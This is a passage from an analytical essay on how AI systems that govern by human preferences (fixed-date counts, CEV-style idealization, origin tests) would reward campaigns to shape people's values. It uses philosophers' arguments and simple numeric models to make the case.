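Carlsmith also denies that people are less free because someone intended them to have the values they have. Suppose someone creates Bob because he will love joy. Bob can still reflect and choose like anyone else, and he would be no freer if he had come to love joy by accident. Carlsmith contrasts this with rewriting the mind of Alice, who already has different values and doesn't want to lose them. Raising a child falls in between, since the child already exists but has few values to override.

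Carlsmith still thinks people can shape values tyrannically. His example is a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. When people try to influence someone who already exists, he gives weight to whether she consents, understands what is happening and can refuse. He also considers an argument much more acceptable than a direct change to her brain. These tests are useful for judging how adults treat a 15-year-old, but they give much less guidance for a three-year-old, who can't meaningfully consent to any upbringing.

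### When a child starts to count

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky used infants to explain why an AI shouldn't begin by working out each person's idealized wishes separately. He noted that a six-month-old's mind doesn't contain the expectation that she become a human adult, which comes from her genes and her parents. An AI that idealized only what was in her mind might therefore turn her into something not recognizably human. He suggested that humanity might require a six-year-old to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding what to become next, but he left that requirement up to humanity's collective wishes.

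A preference-following AI would need a rule for when a child's own preferences start to count. The choice of rule would affect who has an incentive to control her upbringing.

An AI could count children from birth and let their parents speak for them. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed something similar for ordinary elections in 1986. In the 1,000-person society, 480 adults want A and 520 want B. If A's supporters had 300 children and B's had 200, A would win by 780 to 720 without converting anyone. Large families would gain the most influence, and so would anyone who could persuade the parents in them. If each side had 250 children, A could win by converting either six single parents with three children each or 21 childless adults. Custody of a child would also bring political influence. Douglas's objection applies here too, because a teenager who disagreed with her parents would be counted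 in favor of a view she rejected.

If the AI counted people from a fixed age, the parents and schools that influenced them before that age would benefit. Lowering the age from 18 to 12 would strengthen parents, because a group that taught a six-year-old would wait half as long for her support and outsiders would have less time to change her mind. A higher age would give universities, employers and friends more influence. Groups would also fight over the age itself. If most 16- and 17-year-olds wanted A, its supporters would demand that they count. Psychological research might not settle which age to use, since Douglas cited research from his time suggesting that 14-year-olds are nearly as morally mature as adults. Still, a fixed age would leave officials less discretion than a test of each child's education.

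Such a test could require young people to learn about rival views, and perhaps pass an examination like Mill's, before the AI counted their preferences. Suppose a strict church keeps 90 of every 100 children if they never learn about other ways of life, and 70 if they do. If the church shields its children, the AI will count none of the 90. A church that wants political influence would therefore accept the lessons and the loss of 20 members. A community like the Amish might care more about keeping its children and refuse the lessons, and its next generation would then have no say.

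The people who wrote the test would gain the most power, because they would decide which views counted as serious rivals and how much a pupil had to know about them. A majority could use the test to exclude a minority's children, much as Southern US states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Even if an AI could tell perfectly whether a child understood a view, someone would still have to choose which views to test.

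If the AI never added today's children to the people it counted, controlling their upbringing would bring no political gain. Campaigners would concentrate on the people who already counted, because those people would hold all the influence. Yudkowsky's more flexible plan would start with the people alive at the time and include others, such as chimpanzees, if those people's collective wishes favored it. A majority able to decide this would have a reason to admit newcomers who agreed with it.

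### Guaranteeing children a way out

Another approach is to let communities raise children as they like, provided the children can leave. The blogger Scott Alexander explored this in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagined a chain of islands where any large enough group of like-minded people could found a community with its own rules. A central body called UniGov would prevent wars and deal with cross-border problems such as pollution. It would also stop communities from sending unwanted media to one another, so a community could shut out rival views almost completely.

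*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a 2026 essay by an admirer of the idea, describes UniGov as having one narrow job, protecting the right to leave, but Alexander's text gives it much more power over childhood. A child who wanted to leave could go to a UniGov embassy and get free transport to another community, and UniGov would use overwhelming force against anyone who tried to stop her. But Alexander recognized that a child might not know she could leave, or might feel that leaving would betray her family. UniGov would therefore enforce strict laws on child-rearing and send a representative to teach every child a compulsory class about the other communities, the wider world and how to leave. He conceded that the problem has "no perfect, elegant solution".

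Separate communities would reduce the incentive to convert children. If each island made its own rules, a group that converted children on one island would gain no power over the others. But a community would still want to keep its own children, and the class might do little to counter its influence, since an hour a week is only a few percent of a pupil's time in school.

Perhaps few people would use the right to leave. Alexander notes that Americans can easily move to another state, yet few do so for political reasons. Family, friends and work keep them where they are. A child would usually have to leave her parents as well. The right would help a girl who was miserable in her community but do little for one who was content and had never questioned what she had learned. The contented child is also the one whose support a political movement could rely on.

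*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a LessWrong post, asks who would teach the compulsory class, who would write its curriculum and what would restrain the central government. Commenters replied that Alexander was offering a model to help people think about politics, not a blueprint. That is a fair defense of a thought experiment, but the designers of an AI ruler would have to answer these questions. If the AI followed the majority, the majority would in effect write the one class that every child had to attend, including its description of how minorities live.

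## Counting preferences as they stood on a fixed date

Under a fixed-date rule, the AI would count the preferences people held on a stated date and ignore every later change. A majority that wrote the lessons every child had to attend would gain no power from them, because the AI would not count what those children came to want.

The rule fixes both who counts and what those people want, though designers could fix either without the other. Once the list of people is fixed, nobody gains by adding supporters through births, immigration or copied minds. Fixing what the people on the list want prevents anyone from gaining by converting them or making them more fervent.

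Suppose the AI records the views of the 1,000-person society on January 1, when 520 people want policy B and 480 want A. In February, A's supporters convert 21 people. A majority now wants A, but the AI still chooses B. The campaign has no effect on A's chance of winning, so ΔP is zero in the earlier inequality, ΔP × S > C, and the campaign isn't worth any effort, however much A's supporters care. If the AI had fixed only the list of people it counts, the 21 conversions would have been enough for A to win. A could also have won by bringing in 41 newcomers who supported it if the AI had fixed only the existing people's preferences.

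The rule needn't preserve factual mistakes. The man who asked for the poisoned orange juice wanted a drink, and an AI could keep that aim fixed while using the latest information about the juice.

But the rule works only if nobody can change the date. If a current majority could move it to February, A would need the same 21 converts as before. The AI therefore has to overrule most of the people it governs whenever they want a new count.

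### Which date to choose

If the designers announce a date in advance, groups will campaign before it instead of after, and they may not spend any less. Suppose four years of policy are worth 50,000 units to each side, and each spends a quarter of what is at stake, as equal rivals do in a Tullock contest. Over ten elections in forty years, each side would spend 125,000 units. A single count that settled policy for the same forty years would be worth 500,000 units, so each side would again spend 125,000, all before the date. If the count settled policy forever, they would spend more. A single date would also make short-lived persuasion more useful, since opinions would only have to change for a day.

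Keeping the date secret makes it hard to time a last-minute campaign. If the AI picks one month at random from the next ten years, a campaign that shifts preferences for only a month has a 1 in 120 chance of hitting it. Groups could still campaign for the whole ten years, though, and anyone who found out the month would have a large advantage.

Once a date has passed, nobody can change the preferences people held on it. But people may guess which date the AI will use before that date arrives. If they expected it to use the year before its launch, they would campaign as though that year had been announced. They would also fight over which date to use. If A had been more popular in 2015 and B in 2020, A's supporters would want 2015 and B's would want 2020.

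Using a past date would also preserve the effects of earlier efforts to shape opinion. If an AI had governed by Germans' preferences as they stood in 1996, the anti-Semitism that some of them had learned as children under the Nazis would have counted just as much after they died.

Another problem is finding out what people wanted. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that an AI could learn people's values from data that predates any incentive the AI created. She meant this to protect against lying, but it would also help against conversion. Kosoy wondered whether old data would contain enough information. A survey from 2015 might show that a woman went to church every week, but not whether she would want an AI to close every shop in the country on the Sabbath. People who wrote a lot online would also leave much better records than people who didn't.

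Even perfect records might not contain settled preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran object to treating preferences as fixed targets, because people form them partly through interaction, particularly with technology that adapts to its users. If so, a person's preferences on the chosen day depend partly on the technology she has been using and who she has been talking to.

The designers could count again every ten years instead of relying on one day, but then groups would have a reason to campaign before every count. Or they could give each person her own date, such as her 18th birthday. Campaigners would then have no reason to convert adults and would concentrate on children.

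| Variant | When converting people still pays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One announced date | Until the date | Persuasion that fades within weeks can settle policy for good |
| One secret date | Until people learn that it has passed | Anyone who finds out the date can exploit it |
| One past date | Only if people guess the date beforehand | The AI depends on old records and preserves old influence |
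| A new count every ten years | Before every count | Campaigns never end |
| Each person's 18th birthday | Throughout childhood | Adults can't revise the views of their youth |
| A fixed list of people, with their current wishes | Always | Later generations have no say |

### People who arrive after the date

Kosoy would count only the people alive when the AI launches. Her reasons are that the AI can reliably identify and learn about only people who exist, and that its builders need only existing people to agree to the launch. Later people would depend on the wishes of those who came before them. If people today want their descendants to live well, she argues, the AI will look after those descendants because it serves that wish.

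In an online exchange in 2021, another researcher, Joe Collman, pointed out that living well might include having a say. He imagined that 90% of the people alive at launch wanted to share power with later generations, while 10% would agree to this only if they kept their own share. Each time newcomers received a share, it would come entirely from the majority's power, and he feared that the 10% would end up with nearly all the power.

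The share of power held by people who never hand it over depends on the newcomers. Suppose a tenth of the first generation keep their power permanently, with the AI continuing to act on their wishes after they die, and everyone else hands theirs to the next generation. If a tenth of every new generation also refuses to hand over power, the holdouts' share rises from 10% to 19% after one handover and 52% after six. If every newcomer is willing to hand it over, the share stays at 10%.

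Kosoy expected it to stay at 10%, since in her proposal the people alive at launch bargain once and settle everything. She thought this was acceptable in exchange for the holdouts' agreement, and she wasn't sure any alternative had fewer problems. Collman came to think his worry was probably mistaken. He reasoned that the first round of bargaining should find any better arrangement that everyone could accept, and that building one the holdouts wouldn't accept into the AI from the start would lose their support anyway.

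That is a good answer if the launch needs everyone's agreement. If the builders could go ahead without the holdouts, they would have much less reason to give them a permanent share. The arrangement would also give a movement a reason to teach its members, before the launch, never to share power, because those who sincerely refused would keep more of it.

Children alive on the date are a harder case. A two-year-old would be on the list, but nobody would want an AI to treat her at 40 according to what she wanted at two. If the AI waited until she was 18 to record her preferences, it would again have an incentive to control her upbringing.

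### Moral change after the date

If an AI counts only the preferences people held on a fixed date, later propaganda can't change what it does, but neither can any other kind of persuasion. If an AI had governed by people's preferences as they stood in 1800, most of those people would have seen nothing wrong with denying women the vote. Campaigners for women's suffrage could later have convinced nearly everyone alive without changing what the AI did.

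Kosoy has said she doesn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. People can act only on the preferences they have, and these may include a wish for humanity to flourish over the long term. An AI that served people's preferences from 1800 would have served that wish too.

Her reply helps only if people want later generations to be able to correct them. Parfit (1984) explains in *Reasons and Persons* why people rarely want this for a particular belief. If someone can predict a specific change in his values and thinks it will be an improvement, he has in effect already changed his mind. A man in 1800 who was sure that women shouldn't vote had no reason to ask the AI to reverse that judgment later. He might have wanted to leave room for correction in general, but people who are certain of their morals are the least likely to want that.

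Values can also get worse. Parfit considers whether he will grow wiser with age or lose his ideals, and finds neither generally more likely. A fixed date makes sense if values will mostly change for the worse after it, which could be true in a society full of skilled propagandists. Even then, it would be safer to keep that date for a limited period than forever.

### Obeying wishes that people have given up

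People might also object to a fixed date because they no longer want what the AI is giving them, even if they don't claim to have become wiser.

Parfit imagines that he has paid for fifty years into a fund to preserve Venice. His strongest desires were that Venice be saved and that he be one of the people who saved it, and he wanted both even if he later stopped caring. Then he finds a new passion and stops caring. If a desire counts the same whenever he has it, and counts more if it is stronger or lasts longer, the old desires could outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. He would then have to keep paying for something he will never want again. Parfit himself most wanted to be a poet from the age of 7 until he was 24. He still thinks poetry is worthwhile, but it is hard to believe that he has a strong reason to write poems now.

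Parfit finds it even more plausible to ignore an old desire when someone has lost it by changing his values, because the desire depended on a judgment he now rejects. He makes an exception for changes the person himself regards as a corruption.

These examples concern what a person has reason to do for himself, whereas a ruling AI decides for other people. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* has a closer example. Tom doesn't mind whether he sells the house he inherited from his parents. His sister used to be strongly against selling it, but she has changed her mind and now mildly wants him to sell. If Tom weighs her past and present wishes by strength alone, he should keep the house, which frustrates the only wish she still has. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this counterintuitive. An AI that counted only preferences from before she changed her mind would go further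 and give her new wish no weight.

Ignoring all past wishes is also hard to justify. Rønnow-Rasmussen points out that people can fulfill a deathbed wish after the person who made it has died. One could rule out such wishes by saying that only pleasure matters, but then a father's wish that his daughters be happy would count only as far as it gave him pleasure. If past wishes count in full, however, they could in principle justify preferring a world with nobody left alive, if it contained enough of what the dead had wanted. A fixed-date rule would eventually raise a milder version of this problem, because about 120 years after the date, everyone whose wishes the AI was following would be dead.

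Luper argues in *Past Desires and the Dead* that we can accept Parfit's view and still hold that the wishes of the dead matter, and also doubts Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about. Someone who died wanting policy B hasn't changed their mind since, so their wish may deserve more respect than the earlier wish for B of someone who is alive and now wants A.

A defender of the fixed date could reply that promises and wills already bind people to earlier wishes. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks her, and in middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she still owes her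 loyalty to the young man she married, and that her husband can't release her from the promise.

But this case is unusual. As Parfit notes, most people believe that anyone of sound mind can release others from promises made to him. If a general orders an attack and tells his troops to disregard any later order, they should still retreat when he tells them to. People can also rewrite their wills as long as they are competent. And the Russian chose to bind himself, and his decision was about his own land. A fixed-date rule would have the AI bind people who had never asked for it, on questions that affected everyone else. So the comparison supports letting people bind themselves more than it supports binding a whole society.

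### Letting people revise their own wishes

An AI that faithfully followed people's wishes from a fixed date would have to drop some of them later because, as Parfit notes, some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still wants to then. If 41 of B's 520 supporters held their preference on that condition, A's supporters could persuade those 41 to give it up, and A would win by 480 to 479 without converting anyone.

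The designers could go further and let each person replace her recorded wishes, provided that nobody had forced her. This would free the sister from her old opinion about the house and let people respond to moral arguments. It would also bring back most of the incentive to convert people, since A's supporters would again need 21 converts. Threats would no longer work, but the people who changed their minds after talking to a chatbot were not threatened, so their new wishes would count.

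A waiting period, in which the AI accepted a change only if the person confirmed it months later, would help somewhat. In the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, about a seventh of the effect remained after five to ten months. If effects faded at the same rate here, each lasting convert would take about 340 units instead of 50. Winning 21 of them would take about 7,100 units, still far less than the 48,000 that A's supporters would gain.

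The AI would also need a policy on people who wanted to give up the right to revise. If it let them, a movement could urge new converts to bind themselves while still enthusiastic, and those who later drifted away would count as supporters forever. If it didn't, it would be refusing the request Parfit's young Russian made.

The AI could instead let people revise their wishes about their own lives and hold only their external preferences fixed. Outsiders have little to gain by changing what someone wants for herself, so this would let Parfit give up poetry without rewarding anyone for converting him. But views about slavery or women's suffrage are external preferences too, so the AI would prevent revision on the questions where past generations made some of their worst mistakes.

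## Whether idealizing people's values removes the effects of propaganda

Fixing people's preferences at a certain date blocks moral progress along with propaganda, and idealization is meant to block only the propaganda. Suppose an AI had governed people in 1800 by what they would have wanted with more information and more time to think. It might have found that most of them would give up slavery, and it might have ignored views they had recently picked up from a persuasive pamphlet. If idealization could do this reliably, nobody would gain by winning converts.

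### What the AI would have to work out

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) is the best-known proposal for idealizing people's values. It would have an AI model people's minds and predict how their wishes would change if those people were improved in four ways. Each improvement could undo the effects of a different kind of propaganda.

The AI would first work out what people would want if they "knew more". Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew the facts, so Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's volition. An AI could remove the effects of lies in the same way. If campaigners had won support for Sabbath closing by claiming that it halves crime, the AI could check that claim. If it was false, converts who cared only about crime would return to their old view if they knew this.

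They would also have "thought faster", which in the essay includes thinking longer and more intelligently. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana would find a simpler one after another week's thought. Similarly, someone persuaded at a rally might later notice the gap in the argument.

The AI would then work out what people would want if they were "more the people we wished we were". In this example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred's real reason is hatred, but that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, so it leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This could undo the effects of propaganda that stirs up feelings its audience is ashamed of.

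Finally, the idealized people would have "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky didn't want the AI to predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell, because other people help to make us kinder. More contact could undo propaganda that depends on keeping groups apart, but it also exposes people to persuasion again. The AI would have to predict what zealots would say to everyone else, or decide which conversations to leave out.

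Yudkowsky's later account on Arbital gives a simpler description of an idealized person, who knows more, has considered more arguments, and has more self-knowledge and some extra self-control. It also warns against trying CEV with the first powerful AI anyone builds. Even a phrase like "know more" is hard to define without making value judgments.

### Leaving people nothing to fight over

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting procedure. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear they might be wrong about something. To find safeguards against their mistakes, they ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing the same program. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that each side would want the other to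 follow.

Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, and to have the AI work out what he would want if he knew more and thought faster. He thinks they would also tell him to include all of humanity, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. If this is good advice for him, they should follow it too.

The terrorists can accept this because they expect everyone who understood enough would come to Islam. But leaders who suspected that better-informed people would reject their creed would have good reason to refuse. Yudkowsky also limits the argument to builders who fear their own errors, and says he doesn't know whether two projects run by such builders would have anything to fight over.

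Even if every builder accepted the procedure, a church could still try to convert the people whose minds the AI would examine. Whether that was worth doing would depend on how many converts would keep their new faith after idealization.

### The argument that propaganda would wash out

On an optimistic view, idealizing people's values would remove almost all the effects of propaganda, because propaganda works through false beliefs and poor reasoning, and idealization corrects both. Once the AI has corrected them, the people who were persuaded would want what they would have wanted without the propaganda, so it would not change what the AI does.

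Philosophers worked on similar ideas long before anyone applied them to AI. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article by Luke Muehlhauser and the LessWrong user crazy88, traces them back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. According to ideal-adviser theories, something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue it. The theories use her advice rather than what she wants for herself because her needs differ from yours. For example, if she already knows when a movie starts, she has no wish to look it up, but she would advise you to. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveler who craves milk without realizing he is dehydrated. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead.

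Michael Smith comes closest to supplying the premise that the washing-out argument needs. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that when we say people have a reason to do something, we assume that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in those circumstances. If they would, it makes no difference who had persuaded them beforehand. But Smith doesn't claim to have proved that they would agree. He thinks we can find out only by continuing to argue about morality.

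Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* makes a related point about a pill that would make you think it was right to murder 12-year-olds. Taking the pill wouldn't make murder right, so you have no reason to take it. This is a good reply to someone considering the pill, but it is much less useful if a propagandist administered the equivalent last year. The theory identifies what is right for each person by starting from that person's mind at a single moment, so an AI that idealizes a convert's values today starts from a mind the propaganda has already changed. To start from an earlier point, the AI would need some other rule, such as judging preferences by their history.

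### How many conversions would have to survive

Even if the washing-out argument is mostly right, campaigns could continue. In the 1,000-person society, let r be the fraction of conversions that survive idealization. Suppose for now that everyone else would want the same policy after idealization as before, so A starts with 480 supporters. A then needs 21 surviving conversions, which means converting 21/r people.

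| Fraction that survives, r | Converts needed | Cost at 50 units each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | 1,050 |
| 50% | 42 | 2,100 |
| 10% | 210 | 10,500 |
| 5% | 420 | 21,000 |
| 4% | 525 | Impossible, since B has only 520 supporters |

Since A's supporters gain 48,000 units by winning, the campaign is worthwhile in every row where it is possible. Idealization would have to undo about 96% of conversions to remove the incentive. Rising costs would weaken the incentive, but at r = 10% the average cost per convert could more than quadruple before the campaign stopped being worthwhile.

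Uncertainty would help more. A's supporters probably wouldn't know what everyone would want after idealization. Suppose they think A's idealized support is equally likely to be any number from 400 to 600. Each conversion that survives idealization would then raise A's chance of winning by about half a percentage point, which is worth 240 units. At 50 units per attempt, converting people is worthwhile only if more than about 21% of conversions survive. But if the decision lasted for forty years instead of four, victory would be worth ten times as much, and the threshold would fall to about 2%. CEV could easily be a decision that lasts this long, because its first result may determine what governs afterward.

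Yudkowsky also wanted CEV to act only where people's idealized wishes strongly agreed, and to require less agreement for preventing something than for bringing it about. Arbital's example is an AI that stops people from being turned into paperclips but leaves them to choose their own pizza toppings. If A needed 90% support, 420 conversions would have to survive idealization, so even converting every supporter of B would fail unless about 81% of them stayed converted. This rule would deter campaigns for new policies much more than idealization alone.

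It would also make reforms easier to block. If 930 people would agree on a reform after idealization, its opponents would need only 31 conversions that survive idealization to stop it. Yudkowsky soon had doubts about fixing such rules in advance, and he called the rules in his own essay on how much agreement the AI needed obsolete. He worried that if people had to compromise on everything, they could never agree to remove the requirement to compromise. He preferred to let the winners rewrite the procedure if their win was strong enough, which would make a strong win even more valuable to campaigners.

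Nobody has measured r, the share of propaganda's effect that survives idealization, because nobody can idealize a person. The nearest evidence is from ordinary correction, where Emily Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) found that false claims about a politician could keep lowering people's opinion of him after a correction had convinced them the claims were untrue. The 5.8-point excess of committed anti-Semites among Germans who were children under the Nazis gives a rough estimate. If the regime had converted every one of those children, about 6% of the conversions would have survived half a century later. It can't have converted them all, so the real fraction was probably higher. Ideal reflection should undo more of the effect than those fifty years of ordinary life did, but it would have to undo much more for r to be negligible.

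### Values that don't depend on mistakes

Correcting people's errors can undo propaganda only if the propaganda relied on errors. If an AI could establish whether God had commanded the Sabbath, that would settle for many believers whether to keep it. But a movement could teach children to love a shared day of rest without making any claim that an AI could refute. As adults, they might know every relevant fact and still want the shops closed that day.

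Richard Brandt's version of idealization might not remove the effects of propaganda. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person thinks about the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. A desire is irrational if it would fade. Brandt hoped to expose desires that people had absorbed from their culture without any experience to support them. But he accepted that some desires acquired early in childhood might never fade, and these would pass the test. A movement that wanted the desires it promotes to pass would therefore have an incentive to target young children.

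Carlsmith gives a harder example, a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his idealized self has read everything, that self is an egoist. If the AI leaves the novel out of the idealized self's reading, somebody has to explain why. The man now regards the book as brainwashing but would regard it as insightful after reading it, and the AI can't determine which view to trust by learning more facts.

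Arbital would have people consider more arguments "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". An AI would use standards the person endorses to distinguish valid arguments from other influences. Those standards would rule out influences such as a flashing pattern that scrambles people's judgment. This approach works less well for a woman whose church has taught her that outsiders' arguments are tricks, because the church has already shaped her standards.

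Propaganda can also change what kind of person someone wants to be. A church that makes its members ashamed of doubt will produce people who wish they doubted less. An AI that makes them more like the people they wish they were will make them more devout. A zealot might want to outgrow his pity, just as Fred wanted to outgrow his hatred. Carlsmith asks why wishes about one's own desires should take priority, since they are just more desires.

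### When the result depends on the route

Idealization may also give different answers depending on how the AI carries it out. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that a fully informed person would need to know what many different lives are like from the inside. But living one life can change how she judges the next, so the order matters. She could forget each life before starting another, but the sudden return of all her memories might distort her judgment or drive her mad. Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that someone who had absorbed that many points of view might be so different from the original person that the original had no particular reason to take her advice.

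Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that an AI needs only a good estimate of what people value, not a perfect definition. It could simulate many versions of a person, starting at different times in her life and following different paths, and have them vote and trade with one another in a parliament. This might weaken propaganda, since versions from before her conversion could outvote those from after it. But someone who grew up in the movement has no earlier, unconverted version. Whoever chose the starting times would also strongly influence the vote.

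In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky answers Sobel differently. He notes that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. He wants his current values to judge the lives he might lead. This protects people from having their values changed later, but it also preserves any changes that propaganda has already made.

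Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect different people's wishes to agree. One was that if Israelis and Palestinians, or Indians and Pakistanis, hate each other, their hatreds oppose one another, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up. That may be true of rival groups of similar size, but it is less reassuring for a small minority that everyone else hates.

He also accepted that different reasonable procedures might lead to different stable results, and he didn't mind as long as each was a nice place to live. But if people's values could settle in either of two stable patterns, a group that preferred one could campaign to move people to it from the other before idealization. The effect could be permanent, and further reflection would only strengthen it.

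Idealization can still do some good when a person's possible idealized selves don't completely agree. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as they could, however much they disagreed about other things. A wish to persecute people that rests on absurd lies about them would probably be among the easiest to correct. Idealization could therefore remove some of the worst results of propaganda while leaving people with good reason to seek converts on a question like Sabbath closing.

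### Creeds that forbid reflection

Some movements teach people not to examine their beliefs. Yudkowsky considers a version of Fred who refuses to admit that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition "muddled" and wanted the AI to give muddled wishes less weight, so a movement that taught only stubbornness would lose influence.

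But Fred is muddled only because he would mind being wrong. A movement could teach its members that loyalty matters more than accuracy, so that they would calmly keep their faith whatever the facts were. Their wishes would then be consistent, so the AI would have no muddle to discount.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to idealize people as they would wish. If a believer does not want her idealized self to learn what outsiders know, the AI could respect that, and her creed would go uncorrected. Or it could inform her idealized self anyway, which is easier to defend if she refuses only because her leaders have lied about what she would learn. But the AI would then be imposing its designers' idea of good reasoning on someone who rejects it, and she could fairly object that the procedure was not neutral. Yudkowsky says that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition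 while that person protests. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, partly because people are so bad at extrapolating one another's wishes.

If the AI always respected such refusals, it would reward dogmatism. In the 1,000-person society, a movement that kept 90% of its converts after idealization would need 24 converts to win, while one that encouraged its converts to think for themselves and kept only 10% would need 210.

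### Where campaigners would turn next

Groups that expected idealization would stop promoting opinions that fade under scrutiny and try to change deeper values instead. Suppose a deep conversion took 500 units and survived idealization half the time. A would need 42 deep conversions, which would take 21,000 units, still less than half of what its supporters would gain. If only 2% of ordinary conversions survived, deep conversion would be A's only way to win.

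Altruists have already debated whether to try to change society's values for the long term. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) considers efforts to make people care more about animals, God or their ancestors in order to eventually affect how society uses its resources. He thinks such efforts are unlikely to succeed and that success would not be particularly desirable anyway. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* is more favorable to spreading beneficial values, partly because the influence might last into the far future. An AI that idealized people's values would give less scrupulous groups a reason to plan equally far ahead.

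Groups would also have an incentive to influence people's views about how to reflect. A church might teach that people reason well only after prayer, and a party might teach that they must first give up the prejudices of their class. If the AI idealized each person's values in the way that person wanted, it would have to take those beliefs into account. Persuading someone to accept a method of reflection could then change her idealized views on hundreds of policies at once.

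It might be easier still to influence the designers. Suppose one reasonable way of idealizing the 1,000 people produces 510 supporters of A, and another produces 490. Whoever chooses between the two methods decides the policy without converting anyone. The designers must also choose whom to idealize. A commenter on the Arbital entry points out that people could argue for weighting everyone alive equally, weighting people by their current influence, or including the dead or future generations. Carlsmith doubts that any fact about a person makes one idealized version of her authoritative. A person can choose which version of herself to listen to, but under a ruling AI the designers would largely make that choice for everybody.

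Yudkowsky thought these choices would be too technical to attract partisans. He expected the programmers to be choosing between mathematical approaches rather than political parties, and nobody to be able to tell which option would give them power. This is a good protection only as long as nobody can predict the results. A group with a capable AI of its own could estimate how each proposed design would turn out and lobby for the one that favored the group.

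Safeguards against a bad result can also become targets for influence. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. Groups would have an obvious interest in who that person was. Arbital suggests a different check, in case most of humanity turned out to favor something like enslaving artificial people. The AI would also idealize the project's contributors, weighted by how much each had contributed, and let them veto what humanity wanted but not change it. But if donations counted as contributions, a rich movement could buy part of that veto without persuading anybody.

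## Discounting preferences that were produced by manipulation

Idealization starts from the mind a person has now, so it can preserve the effects of past propaganda. A test of origin instead gives a preference less weight, or none, if she came to hold it through an unacceptable process. If she had recently come to support Sabbath closing, for example, the result would depend on whether somebody had tricked her into it.

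Courts already use such a test for wills. If a nurse pressures a dying patient into leaving her everything, a court can set the will aside for undue influence, even if he knew exactly what he was signing. Kanwal and Tran point to a similar practice in medicine, where informed consent rules separate a patient's own preferences from those produced by coercion or illness. But courts and doctors look at one person at a time, usually when something seems wrong. An AI ruler would have to apply a test to everyone, and its designers would have to decide which influences were unacceptable.

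### Wanting less because less is available

In the fable of the sour grapes, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, points out that it would be odd to justify giving the fox no grapes by saying he doesn't want any, since he stopped wanting them only because he expected to go without. The fox has an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to what is available. Elster objects to how the preference arose, not to what the fox prefers. He is equally suspicious of preferences that come from conformity, from a need to be different, or from an obsession with novelty.

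Elster also explains why the origins of preferences matter more in politics than in shopping. Unlike a shopper's choice, which mostly affects herself, a citizen's choice affects other people, who can reasonably object if defective preferences decide how they live. On this view, an AI has more reason to examine why someone wants every shop closed on the Sabbath than why she likes pineapple on pizza.

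The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. Someone who has learned to expect little may say that she is content. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, this is a common reason for refusing to measure well-being by happiness or satisfied desires. Nussbaum argues in *Women and Human Development* that habit, fear, low expectations and unjust conditions can deform even people's wishes for their own lives. She describes a government program that had challenged the long-settled preferences of a group of Indian women. When she asked them what had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now." The program was itself an attempt to change what people wanted, so a test that discounted every preference shaped by outside influence would also discount the preferences it produced.

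Adaptive preferences could help a majority keep power without persuading anybody. If policy A closed shops on the Sabbath for ten years, some supporters of policy B might decide they had never much liked shopping that day. A's narrow lead would grow, and the AI would record the change as sincere.

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, would filter preferences partly by their content. People who count every satisfied wish as good have trouble explaining why a sadist's pleasure shouldn't count as much as a hungry person's meal. The usual answer is to give potential victims rights. Goodin thinks we should try to clean up "dirty" preferences before overriding them, because a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what lies behind it. Laundering might protect a 49% minority from a majority that would enjoy seeing them suffer, while a test of where preferences come from might not, since Elster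 sees no way to rule out spite that is entirely a person's own.

### What a person would think of her own history

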